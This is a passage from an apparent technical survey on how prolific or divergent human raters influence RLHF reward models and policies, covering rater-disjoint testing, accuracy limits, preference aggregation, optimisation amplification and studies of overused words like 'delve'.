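Raters who compare responses usually write nothing that goes into training, so the tests can use only their choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference datasets do not reliably include rater codes, so outsiders often can't run the tests.

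Each choice between two responses gives at most one bit of information about who made it, so telling 50 raters apart takes at least six choices from each, and in practice many more, because raters often agree. Suppose one rater picks the longer response 80% of the time and another picks it half the time. If the only evidence is one choice of the longer response, the odds that the first rater made it are only 8 to 5. If the same person picked the longer response in 16 of 20 comparisons, the odds are about 47 to 1.

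Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, found the same kind of build-up when they trained classifiers to tell human judges from AI ones. The classifiers used only the verdicts, the responses, and features such as length and style. On comparisons from HelpSteer3, F1 rose from 0.64 for a single judgement to 0.85 for a batch of 16. Discarding the strength of each preference and keeping only its direction cut F1 from 0.73 to 0.58. On HelpSteer2, which has several scores for each response, detection was almost perfect. Individual raters should be harder to identify than AI judges, because two people probably differ less than a person and a machine do.

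Judgements do reflect personal habits, though. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, predicted individual toxicity ratings substantially better when they gave a model each rater's past ratings, demographics and survey answers. Demographics alone may not help much. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that adding them gave a negligible gain in predicting the ratings of people who were not in the training data. Adding identifiers didn't help either, as expected, since those people's identifiers weren't in the training data.

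A reward model can learn a rater's preferences without being able to recognise her, because her choices affect how it scores responses to everyone's questions. A poor result on the recognition test therefore should not do much to reassure a developer whose preference data comes mostly from a few raters. The developer would learn more by testing the reward model on raters whose data was not used to train it.

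The risk is different when the same person writes the prompts and judges the responses, as Anthropic's raters did for its helpful and harmless data. A reward model could, in principle, learn to associate a rater's way of asking questions with her preferences, and score responses to her prompts differently from responses to everyone else's. Running the recognition test on the prompts alone would show whether the model has enough information to do this. WebGPT's questions don't reveal who rated the answers, because nearly all of them came from Reddit.

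### Prompts and demonstrations

The findings of Geva and colleagues apply most directly to the text that raters write. InstructGPT's raters wrote 89% of the training prompts for its demonstration stage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that they also wrote 1,550 of the 1,653 prompts OpenAI used for validation at that stage. If the same people wrote both sets, a good validation score would partly reflect the model's training on those people's writing. Both Geva and colleagues and Yang and colleagues recommend using different raters for the training and test sets.

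A developer who generates several prompts from one rater's instruction, as OpenAI did, should keep all of them on the same side of the train-test split, even when rater codes are missing.

When raters write demonstrations, one rater's habits can become part of how the model writes. The OpenBookQA raters wrote the model's input, so the worst result of learning a shortcut was a wrong answer to a question someone else had written. A developer could check for a rater's influence by adapting the method that Chen and colleagues used. This would involve training a classifier to recognise the busiest raters from groups of about 50 demonstrations, then running it on groups of the finished model's answers to the same kinds of prompt. If the classifier attributes most of those groups to one rater, the model has probably picked up some of that rater's style.

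## Testing a reward model on raters it has not seen

A reward model that has learned widely shared preferences should predict new raters' choices about as well as those of the raters it was trained on. If its predictions are clearly worse for new raters, part of what it learned applies only to the original raters. A developer can check this by splitting the comparisons so that no rater appears in both the training and test sets.

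### Splitting by rater and by prompt

Holding out raters is not enough. When several raters judge the same pair of responses, a held-out rater's comparison may concern a pair that the model has already trained on with someone else's verdict. When raters write their own prompts, a new rater brings new subjects, and a drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with her taste. The developer should therefore divide the raters and the prompts separately, as *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) does. If a fifth of each is held out and everyone's work is spread evenly over the prompts, the comparisons divide like this:

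| | Prompts used in training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Raters used in training | 64% (the training set) | 16% |
| New raters | 16% | 4% |

The effect of changing raters is the difference between the model's accuracy on new prompts rated by familiar raters (16% of the data) and its accuracy on new prompts rated by new raters (4%).

Some raters are harder to predict than others, perhaps because they click carelessly. Repeating the test until each rater has been held out once evens out these differences in the average. To judge a single rater, the developer can apply the augmentation test to her comparisons, again keeping the training set the same size because less data lowers accuracy. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%. Holding out WebGPT's five busiest contractors could have halved the data and lowered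 accuracy by about that much, even if their preferences were typical.

The test also uses up a lot of comparisons. Holding out a fifth of the raters and a fifth of the prompts would leave only 800 of 20,000 comparisons with both a new rater and a new prompt. At an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error would be 1.6 points, or more if choices by the same rater resemble one another, so one round could easily miss a three-point drop. Five rounds, each holding out a different fifth of the raters and prompts, would give 4,000 test comparisons and reduce the standard error to 0.7 points.

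*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a benchmark that splits users so that every part has a similar mix of people with many comparisons and people with few. This is sensible for measuring average performance, but a rater who supplied a tenth of the data is better held out alone, since the developer most needs to know about her influence.

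### InstructGPT's five groups

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI reports splitting its InstructGPT labelers into five groups, training a reward model on four of them and testing it on the fifth. It did this for each group in turn, with three random seeds. The reward models predicted the choices of the left-out group with 69.6% accuracy (±0.9), compared with 72.4% (±0.4) for labelers in the training set.

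The decrease is small, as the researchers said, but it is probably not zero, because combining the two margins gives about ±1 on a difference of 2.8 points. Guessing would score 50%, so the reward models lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing when the raters changed. With about 40 labelers, each of the five groups had around eight people, and the average could hide a much larger drop in one group. In a repeat of the test, both figures should come from comparisons the model has not trained on, because memorized verdicts would raise the score for familiar raters and exaggerate the gap.

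OpenAI also hired a separate set of labelers, who produced no training data, to evaluate the finished policy. They preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training labelers did. The researchers concluded that their models were not simply overfitting to the training labelers' preferences.

That conclusion is fair, but the test was easy to pass. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, and the largest InstructGPT model beat a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Someone who found InstructGPT too wordy or too cautious would usually still have picked it over a model that often ignored the request. A harder test would have had the new labelers choose between two versions of InstructGPT, each trained on different raters' comparisons. The researchers described the experiment as preliminary and asked for more work on broader groups of users and on inputs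 where people disagree.

### New people with familiar instructions

The raters in these tests were all fairly similar to those who supplied the training data. The left-out groups had passed the same screening test and worked on the same project. The separately hired labelers skipped the screening but came through the same vendors and worked to similar instructions. They agreed with one another slightly more often than the training labelers did (77.3% against 72.6%), which gives no sign that they were a more varied group.

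New raters who follow the same instructions as the original raters will reproduce any bias in those instructions. InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much, listing several possible answers to a simple question that had one fairly clear answer. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model had learned to do the same. New labelers with the same instructions would also reward hedging, so the reward model would predict their choices well and the test would not reveal the problem.

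In the WebGPT study by Nakano and colleagues, the regular contractors followed a seven-step procedure with detailed criteria for judging sources and claims. The researchers worried that these criteria might not match those of real users, so for one evaluation they hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions. They asked these contractors only which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which would be more helpful to the person who asked. The new contractors preferred the best model's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

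This is better evidence that the model's appeal extended beyond its own raters, but it is hard to say how much better. Under the regular procedure, raters preferred the same model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. That figure can't be compared with the one from the new contractors, because the competing answers were different and many of the Reddit ones were low-effort. The researchers trusted the test with new contractors less than the regular procedure. They had removed the references to make the answers look more alike, which made facts harder to check, and they had given the contractors so little instruction that nobody could be sure what criteria they had used.

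To separate the effects of the raters and the instructions, a developer could give the same pairs to regular raters with the full instructions, new raters with the full instructions, and new raters with minimal instructions. If the results change only when the instructions do, hiring more raters will not help much.

### How accurate a reward model can be

An accuracy of 70% may be good if the raters often disagree with each other. No model can predict everyone's choice on a pair that divides people, so the raters' agreement rate limits the accuracy of even the best possible model.

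Take one pair of responses, and let m be the share of the rater pool that prefers the more popular one, so m is at least one half. A model that doesn't know who is judging can do no better than name the popular response every time, and it will be right with probability m. Two raters picked at random agree if both choose the popular response or both choose the other:

agreement on the pair = m² + (1 − m)² = (1 + d²) / 2, where d = 2m − 1

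The best accuracy on the same pair, written with the same d, is (1 + d) / 2. Over a whole dataset, the agreement rate a therefore gives the average of d², which is 2a − 1, while the best accuracy depends on the average of d. An average can never be larger than the square root of the average of the squares, so

best accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With a = 0.73, the square root of 0.46 is 0.68, and the limit is 84%. InstructGPT's training labelers and WebGPT's contractors both agreed about 73% of the time. (The formula assumes that every verdict is a definite choice. WebGPT allowed ties and counted a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement, so the limit is only approximate there.)

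A model could reach 84% only if raters split 84 to 16 on every pair. Real pairs vary, which lowers the limit. Suppose raters were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. They would still agree 73% of the time, but the best possible model would match a rater on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the split ones, for an accuracy of 73%. The limit cannot fall below the agreement rate, because the chance that two raters agree on a pair is never larger than the majority's share of raters. The best possible accuracy for InstructGPT's labelers was thus between 73% and 84%, and the reward models' 72.4% on familiar raters could have been close to that limit or more than ten points below it.

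To narrow that range, a developer needs a set of comparisons that many raters have judged, like the 100 or so that every WebGPT contractor completed. Counting the majority on each pair gives too high a figure when there are few raters. For example, three raters who chose by tossing a coin would produce an average majority of 75%. A better method is to check each rater's choice against the majority of the others.

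The limit on accuracy depends on the pairs as well as the raters. Removing close calls from the test set raises both agreement and the limit, so agreement and accuracy must be measured on the same kind of pairs. The limit also applies only if the model's inputs don't reveal who is judging. If accuracy on a random split is well above the limit, the model may be using clues to the raters' identities, perhaps from the prompts they write, and that advantage would disappear with new raters.

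### Which habits a reward model can learn

Raters can disagree without having different habits. A tired rater who clicks at random lowers everyone's measured accuracy, but her mistakes follow no pattern that the reward model could learn. The model can learn a rater's habit only if she is consistent and the text contains whatever she is reacting to.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined how much disagreement between raters comes from error and how much from more lasting causes. They obtained the individual raters' verdicts for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including HelpSteer2 samples left out of the public release because of high disagreement. They counted a pair as divided if raters chose different responses, unless every rater's preference was slight or a tie. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the divided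 pairs and sorted them by apparent cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the raters seemed to disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How to interpret an unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
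| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual preferences rather than their mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of it. The exact percentages are less certain, because the researchers were inferring other people's reasons from the text. When three of them independently sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

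The table also does not show that any particular rater was consistent. If two raters disagree about a long answer, one of them may always prefer short answers or may have preferred a short one only that time. Preferences about length, format and refusal seem the most likely to be consistent, because the same choice comes up in thousands of prompts. How a rater interpreted one ambiguous request probably does little to predict how they will interpret the next.

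How much a rater's consistent habit affects the reward model depends on her share of the comparisons and on the other raters' habits. If one rater supplies half the comparisons and, on pairs of equal quality, picks the longer response 80% of the time while everyone else picks it half the time, the longer response wins 65% of these comparisons. The reward model therefore learns to favour length. Predicting the longer response is right 65% of the time on a random split, but only 50% of the time on new raters who resemble the rest of the pool. If she had supplied only 2% of the comparisons, the longer response would have won 50.6%, leaving almost no preference for length to learn. Opposite habits can also cancel out. If half the data came from a rater who preferred long responses and half from one who preferred short ones equally strongly, the model would learn no preference about length.

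### What standard reward models do with a divided pair

In principle, a reward model trained with the standard loss can represent disagreement among raters. If a share q of raters choose response A, the average loss on the pair is lowest when the model predicts A with probability q. The ideal gap between the two responses' scores is therefore log 3, or about 1.1, when three of four raters choose A, and zero when they split evenly. Many developers instead train on the majority vote, which treats a three-to-one split as unanimous and widens the gap.

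Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using either majority votes or every rater's verdict, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority votes gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on every verdict. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the averages were 0.66 and 0.58. Training on every verdict made the model less confident overall but no better at identifying which pairs divided people.

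The researchers tested this by treating a small gap between a model's scores for two responses as a sign that raters strongly disagreed. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random pair that divided raters as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on. Guessing scores 0.5. Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on the two datasets, whichever labels they trained on. Two much larger reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. A regression model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores gave an average gap of 1.57 points on pairs where raters agreed and 1.34 on pairs where they had strongly preferred opposite responses.

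Accuracy alone would not have revealed any of this. The researchers also trained a reward model that predicts both an average score and a spread of scores for each response. Its accuracy was within 0.1 points of the standard model's on both datasets, yet it scored 0.62 and 0.58 at identifying pairs on which raters disagreed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) applies the same idea by training on labels that record how the raters' votes were split.

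A developer can conclude only a limited amount from a small drop in accuracy on new raters. The reward model may predict the new raters' choices nearly as well as the original raters' and still give a policy a large reward for long, heavily formatted answers that many of the new raters dislike. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs on which raters agree and pairs on which they disagree would help, because the easy pairs in the first group can hide a large drop in the second.

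### Tests on new raters since 2025

Most recent results on new raters come from research on reward models that adapt to individual users. For comparison, these papers often include an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's choices together. Many use PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries each held five or six conversations with various language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and scored the responses.

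*PEBS* (2026) notes that people use a 0–100 scale differently, so a reward model trained on everyone's pooled scores fits an average that matches no actual rater.

The benchmark in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* splits PRISM by user, with 280 people for training, 65 for validation and 378 for testing. Accuracy on PRISM can be fairly low, and a larger model may not help. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 63.3% on a version of PRISM for a fine-tuned reward model with 8 billion parameters and 63.4% for one with 70 billion. However, the larger model did better on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models (71% against 67%).

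A worldwide pool may be harder to predict, but comparing 63% with InstructGPT's 69.6% doesn't show this, because the prompts, models and scoring are all different. A developer also needs separate accuracy figures for familiar and new users to learn anything about raters' influence, and an agreement rate to tell whether the accuracy is low. An agreement rate is hard to get from PRISM because, as *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* points out, its design prevents users and prompts from overlapping, so different people did not judge the same pairs. If two PRISM users would agree on only 54% of pairs, the limit on accuracy would be about 64%, and the reward model's 63% would be close to it. If they would agree on 75%, the reward model is at least 11 points short of the limit.

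In *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), "unseen" raters are people who were absent from training but supply a few comparisons before the test so that the model can adapt to them. An ordinary reward model gets no such comparisons from a new rater, so these papers' scores will tend to overstate how well it would do. Bose and colleagues also argue that methods which build a profile of each user from past choices need a lot of data from each person and work poorly for new users who have supplied only a little. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) notes that an earlier proposal to train as many models as there are raters makes no provision for new people.

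## How a prolific rater's taste reaches the model's behaviour

Each stage of training between a rater's choices and the answers a user sees can strengthen or weaken the effect of her preference for bulleted lists. Some developers add a stage in which they use the reward model to label far more data than people judged.

### One rater against ten

Suppose eleven raters compare bulleted answers with plain ones that are equally good in other ways. One rater supplies half the comparisons and picks the bulleted answer 90% of the time. The other ten supply 5% each and pick it 40% of the time. Across the dataset, the bulleted answer wins 65% of the comparisons:

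0.50 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.65

To see what the reward model learns from this, write pᵢ for rater i's share of the comparisons, qᵢ for the rate at which she picks the bulleted answer, and g for the gap between the two answers' scores. The average loss is

L(g) = −Q · log σ(g) − (1 − Q) · log(1 − σ(g)), where Q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_R q_R

The slope of this loss is σ(g) − Q, so the loss is lowest when σ(g) = Q, where the gap g equals log(Q / (1 − Q)). Raters affect the gap only through Q, and each rater's rate counts toward Q in proportion to her share. Here Q is 0.65, so the bulleted answer ends up 0.62 points ahead.

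Counting each person equally gives the opposite result. The average of the eleven rates is (0.90 + 10 × 0.40) / 11, or 44.5%, and the gap is −0.22. Ten of the eleven raters lean towards plain answers, but a reward model trained in the ordinary way learns to favour bullets because the eleventh labelled so much of the data.

Raters overall choose bullets more than half the time once her share of the data passes 20%, because 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.50. A rater who picked bullets 60% of the time would need a share of more than 50%.

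Her share of the data also limits how far she can move the pooled rate. If she supplied half the data and chose bullets every time, the rate would rise only to 70%. With 5% of the data, she could raise it to 43% at most.

### Ranking by average wins

When there are only two kinds of answer, the pooled rate determines which ranks higher. But a reward model has to score many responses consistently, and when raters disagree, there may be no set of scores that reproduces every pooled rate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary training then ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. Here, a response's Borda count is its average win rate against all the responses it could be compared with.

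This follows from the loss. At its lowest point, each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins (leaving aside a small penalty that keeps the scores finite):

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a chosen over b)

Of any two responses, the one with the higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

The rule can help a prolific rater even when most of the data is against her. Suppose she supplies 40% of the comparisons on every pair of answers. The other raters all rank a plain answer first, a bulleted one second and a table last. She prefers the bulleted answer, then either the plain answer or the table. The average win rates depend on which of those two she puts last:

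| | She puts the table last | She puts the plain answer last |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 80% | 60% |
| Bulleted answer | 70% | 70% |
| Table | 0% | 20% |

If she ranks the plain answer last, the bulleted answer comes first overall, even though 60% of direct comparisons between the two favour the plain one. She may dislike plain answers, or she may have worked out that ranking them last helps her favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. The incentive is greater for someone who supplies 40% of the data than for someone who supplies 1%.

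The order also depends on what else is in the dataset. Without tables, the plain answer would win whatever she did.

Comparisons also don't record how strong a rater's preference is. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on college applications and learns from its users' choices. Most users are well off and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The few students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain. In the same way, a prolific rater's mild preference, repeated across thousands of comparisons, can outweigh the strong preferences of people who made few.

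The ranking matches the average benefit when disagreement works like random noise that is the same for every response. But the researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a reward model that can give any response any score. None of these holds in practice. Developers usually compare responses sampled from a model, so common kinds of answer appear in more comparisons than rare ones, and being preferred to a common kind of answer has more effect on a response's score.

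An experiment in the paper shows similar averaging on real data. The researchers trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, or both, and tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful response. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above a safe one for 52% of the jailbreaks, compared with 4% for the harmlessness model and 25% for the combined model. The raters were following different instructions rather than their own tastes, but the combined model had no information about which instructions applied to a comparison, just as an ordinary reward model has no information about who made it.

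### A compromise that suits neither rater

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated two raters who judge coffee by its temperature, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. For each comparison, the simulation picked a rater at random, served two coffees at random temperatures and recorded the choice without the rater's name. A model fitted to these choices would serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater enjoys, because lukewarm coffee beats hot coffee when the first rater judges and iced coffee when the second does.

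The researchers then repeated the experiment with text. They trained one small language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and used the two models as simulated raters. They assigned each of 32,768 sentence pairs at random to one rater, which chose between the two sentences. A third model, trained on these choices, wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either rater did.

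In a control run, a single simulated rater liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, and the model learned to write both kinds. The method could therefore learn a mixed taste from one rater, but not from two raters with opposite tastes.

The raters were artificial and had strongly opposed preferences, so the experiment shows what can go wrong rather than how often it does. If one rater supplied most of the choices, the compromise should move towards her favourite and serve the other rater even worse.

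### One rater for a whole kind of prompt

In the examples so far, raters judged a random selection of pairs. A rater has much more influence over a kind of prompt that only she judges, as can happen with a rare language or specialism.

Suppose a dataset has 20,000 comparisons, of which 300 concern legal questions, and one rater judges all 300. She supplies 1.5% of the dataset but all of its evidence about legal answers. If she picks the bulleted answer 90% of the time, the pooled rate on those prompts is 90% and the ideal gap is log 9, or 2.2 points. That is more than three times the gap in the first example, where she supplied half the data.

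Only a separate count of the effective number of raters for legal questions would reveal this. The figure for the whole dataset would barely change. An agreement rate wouldn't show it either, because with one label per comparison, as was usual for InstructGPT, there is no second label to compare with hers.

The loss also treats a single verdict as certain. If one person has judged a pair once, the pooled rate is either 0% or 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores widens. The gap doesn't grow indefinitely, because training ends and because the reward model uses the same weights for other prompts on which people chose differently. The majority preference for plain answers elsewhere in the dataset would therefore somewhat weaken the legal rater's influence.

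### From a slight lead to a constant habit

In the example with eleven raters, the bulleted answer won 65% of the training comparisons, and the reward model accurately gave it a 65% chance of winning. A policy trained to maximise the reward may use bullets much more or much less than 65% of the time.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example of this. Suppose 10% of the policy's responses have bullets, and any bulleted response gets a higher reward than every plain one. The developer then gets a bulleted response whenever at least one of the n samples has bullets. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 81% for 16 samples and over 99% for 64.

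A lead of 0.62 points may not be decisive, because responses also differ in other qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. The last column of the table assumes that these qualities add normally distributed variation to the scores, with a standard deviation of one point, and that they are the same on average for both kinds of response.

| Responses drawn | Bulleted responses chosen if bullets are decisive | Bulleted responses chosen if bullets add 0.62 points |
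|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 16% |
| 16 | 81% | 23% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 30% |

The rater's taste therefore matters most when the responses are otherwise about equally good. On a hard mathematics problem, where most samples are wrong, the correct one should win whether or not it uses bullet points. On a request for dinner ideas, bullet points may well decide which response wins.

Reinforcement learning can have a stronger effect. Dumoulin and colleagues give the formula, which they take from Rafailov and colleagues, for the policy that best balances the reward against the penalty β for drifting from the reference model:

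π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

A reward lead of g points multiplies the odds of a response by exp(g / β). The next table applies this to a model that starts with bullets in 10% of its responses, assuming that bulleted and plain responses are otherwise equally good. It compares the gap the reward model learns when every comparison counts equally with the gap it would learn if every rater counted equally.

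| β | Responses with bullets, every comparison equal (gap +0.62) | Responses with bullets, every person equal (gap −0.22) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1% |

With a weak penalty, the same eleven people's choices lead to a model that nearly always uses bullets or one that almost never does, depending only on how the developer weights those choices. Neither model would use bullets at a rate close to the 65% or 44.5% in the data.

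The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, and developers generally stop well before that point. Other features of a response will also affect its score. The table is therefore a better guide to which way training pushes a model, and how much harder it pushes as the penalty shrinks, than to how a particular model will behave.

### Copying a few people's judgements onto millions of pairs

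A slight preference can also harden before anyone trains the policy. Suppose a developer uses the eleven raters' reward model to label a million new pairs, and records only which response scored higher. On every pair that is otherwise equal, the bulleted response gets the label, because a lead of 0.62 is still a lead. The raters' 65% has become 100%, and a second reward model trained on these labels would see no sign that anyone disagreed. (Choosing each label at random, with the probability that the first model predicts, would keep the rate at 65%.)

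*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Skywork AI extended a small team's judgements to tens of millions of response pairs. They collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Each pair already had a label for the better response, but many labels were unreliable, so the team worked in stages to decide which to use.

| Stage | Pairs | Who or what judged them |
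|---|---|---|
| Seed | 80,000 | people and language models |
| Stage 1, in eight rounds | about 1 million in total | people for fewer than 500,000, language models for the rest |
| Stage 2 | the rest of the 40 million | reward models and language models only |
| Final training set | 26 million | |

In each round of Stage 1, the team trained a reward model on the pairs that language models had labelled and tested it on the pairs that people had labelled. For each pair that the reward model got wrong or had low confidence on, they took up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked data. Language models then labelled these, using prompts that included similar pairs and their human labels as examples.

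For Stage 2, the team also trained a "gold" reward model using only the pairs that people had verified. One filter kept a pair only if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model from Stage 1. Another kept a pair without further labelling if the best Stage 1 model gave the originally chosen response a probability above 0.5, even if only slightly above.

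All of this depended on fewer than 20 trained annotators and some of the paper's authors, who helped without extra pay. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At that rate, the final training set had more than 200 pairs for every human judgement. It would still have had 52 if people had verified the full 500,000. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report the team's weekly output but not each annotator's share, so the effective number of raters could be much lower than 20. Machines approved most of the labels in the finished dataset, so counting labels would not reveal the small group of people those machines learned from.

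Some evidence suggests that the process reproduced the team's judgements even on matters of taste. The researchers relabelled the human-verified pairs in several ways and compared the results with the original human labels. On subjective pairs, language models alone agreed with the team 63% of the time, people without AI tools 76%, and a combination of language models, human curation and retrieved examples 84%.

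But individual taste probably had less influence than one might infer from these numbers. Annotators followed a written protocol and used guidelines that language models had drafted for each pair. They prioritised objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded those they couldn't decide. In a test of annotation methods, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The full protocol, which included search engines and AI assistants, improved it by 3.2 points. Much of what the models learned may therefore have come from the protocol. The researchers acknowledge that this structured approach may miss minority preferences.

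The resulting reward model also did well at predicting the choices of people outside the annotation team. On a benchmark of 16,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, the 8-billion-parameter version was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the team's previous model of the same size. That would be surprising if the model had mainly learned its annotators' quirks. A small team can evidently teach a reward model much that other people agree with, though a model with high average accuracy could still have learned one member's taste in format or tone.

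The team also noticed that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to pick up superficial patterns such as text format. They published no figures for this and described it as under-studied. If the effect is real, conflicting raters may push a reward model toward superficial patterns as well as cancel each other out.

### Overused words in finished models

Evidence from finished models is harder to interpret, because outsiders rarely know what the raters chose. Researchers have looked most closely at vocabulary. After ChatGPT came out, words such as "delve" and "intricate" suddenly became much more common in scientific abstracts. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words whose use had risen sharply without an obvious reason and which ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did.

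The researchers found no sign that ChatGPT used words such as "delve" so often because it was repeating its original training data, since the words were far less common in other scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in abstracts by ChatGPT. They also tested a popular theory that the words came from raters whom companies had hired in countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" was supposedly more common. They checked collections of English from different countries, most of them about a million words long, and didn't find that the words were especially common in any of them.

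They also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one before and one after fine-tuning and RLHF. ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable than human ones to the later version, but slightly less predictable to the earlier one. This suggests that something in the later training made the difference, though not necessarily the raters' choices. An experiment in which people chose between abstracts with and without the words was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have become wary of "delve".

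Juzek and Ward tried again with a newer model, Llama 3.2, in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave its Base and Instruct versions the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The Instruct version, which had been through instruction tuning and direct preference optimization, used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the Base version. That figure is unreliable because the Base version used the word only once or twice in over two million words. "Underscore" is a better example, with its frequency rising 29-fold, from 4.3 per million words in the Base version to 124.9 in the Instruct version.

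For the new experiment, the researchers had Llama Instruct write many summaries from the same keywords, then selected 30 pairs of summaries of similar length, one with many of the suspect words and the other with few. They recruited 400 participants, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because companies often hire raters in the Global South. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too quickly, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the summary with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

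The researchers call this preference highly significant (p < 0.01), but that calculation treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave up to 20 ratings and each pair received about 135. They also fitted a model that accounts for differences between participants and between pairs. It gave the same 52.4%, but its reported significance is for a difference from zero, not from the 50% expected by chance. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is not significant by the usual standard.

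"Nuanced", the word with the largest rise, didn't fit the theory either. When the summary with more suspect words included it, participants chose that summary only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" had, but say they would need more data to be sure.

A preference of 52.4% is large enough to matter. It corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1, and with β at 0.1, ideal optimisation would multiply the odds of the preferred text by 2.6. The researchers also cite earlier work in which slight preferences about bold type and emoji had large effects on a model's behaviour. But 2.6 is far below 29, and it applies to all the suspect words in a summary together, so a taste this weak would need much stronger optimisation or another contributing cause to reach 29.

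The overuse of words like "underscore" has several possible explanations. Llama Instruct also learned from example answers (instruction tuning), and if those were full of "underscore", the model could have picked up the word without anyone preferring it in a comparison. Juzek and Ward doubt this, since they know of no evidence that instruction tuning causes overuse, but their experiment doesn't rule it out. Raters who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality, whatever their own taste. Raters also tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The instructions to raters are another possible cause, as with InstructGPT's hedging.

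The explanation affects how a dataset should be built. Spreading the work more evenly would help if the words come from a few busy raters who like them, but if skimming is to blame, a thousand raters who skim would produce the same result as forty.

Neither study can separate these possibilities, because the experiments tested the shared taste of a large group. No participant in the later study supplied more than 0.5% of the ratings. A strong preference held by one prolific rater could have the same effect on a model as a slight preference held by everyone, and the cause could not be identified from the model's vocabulary alone. Identifying it would require the comparisons used to train Llama and a record of who made each one, and Meta has published neither.

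## Measuring what changes when one rater is removed

A rater-disjoint test measures how well a model predicts new people's choices, but not how much any one of the original raters influenced the model. A developer who knows who made each comparison can estimate that influence directly by working out how the results would differ without a given rater. There are three main ways to do this, and the fastest takes only minutes.

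| Procedure | Output to compare | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resample whole raters | Spread in accuracy, pooled preferences or rankings | Minutes, if no model needs retraining |
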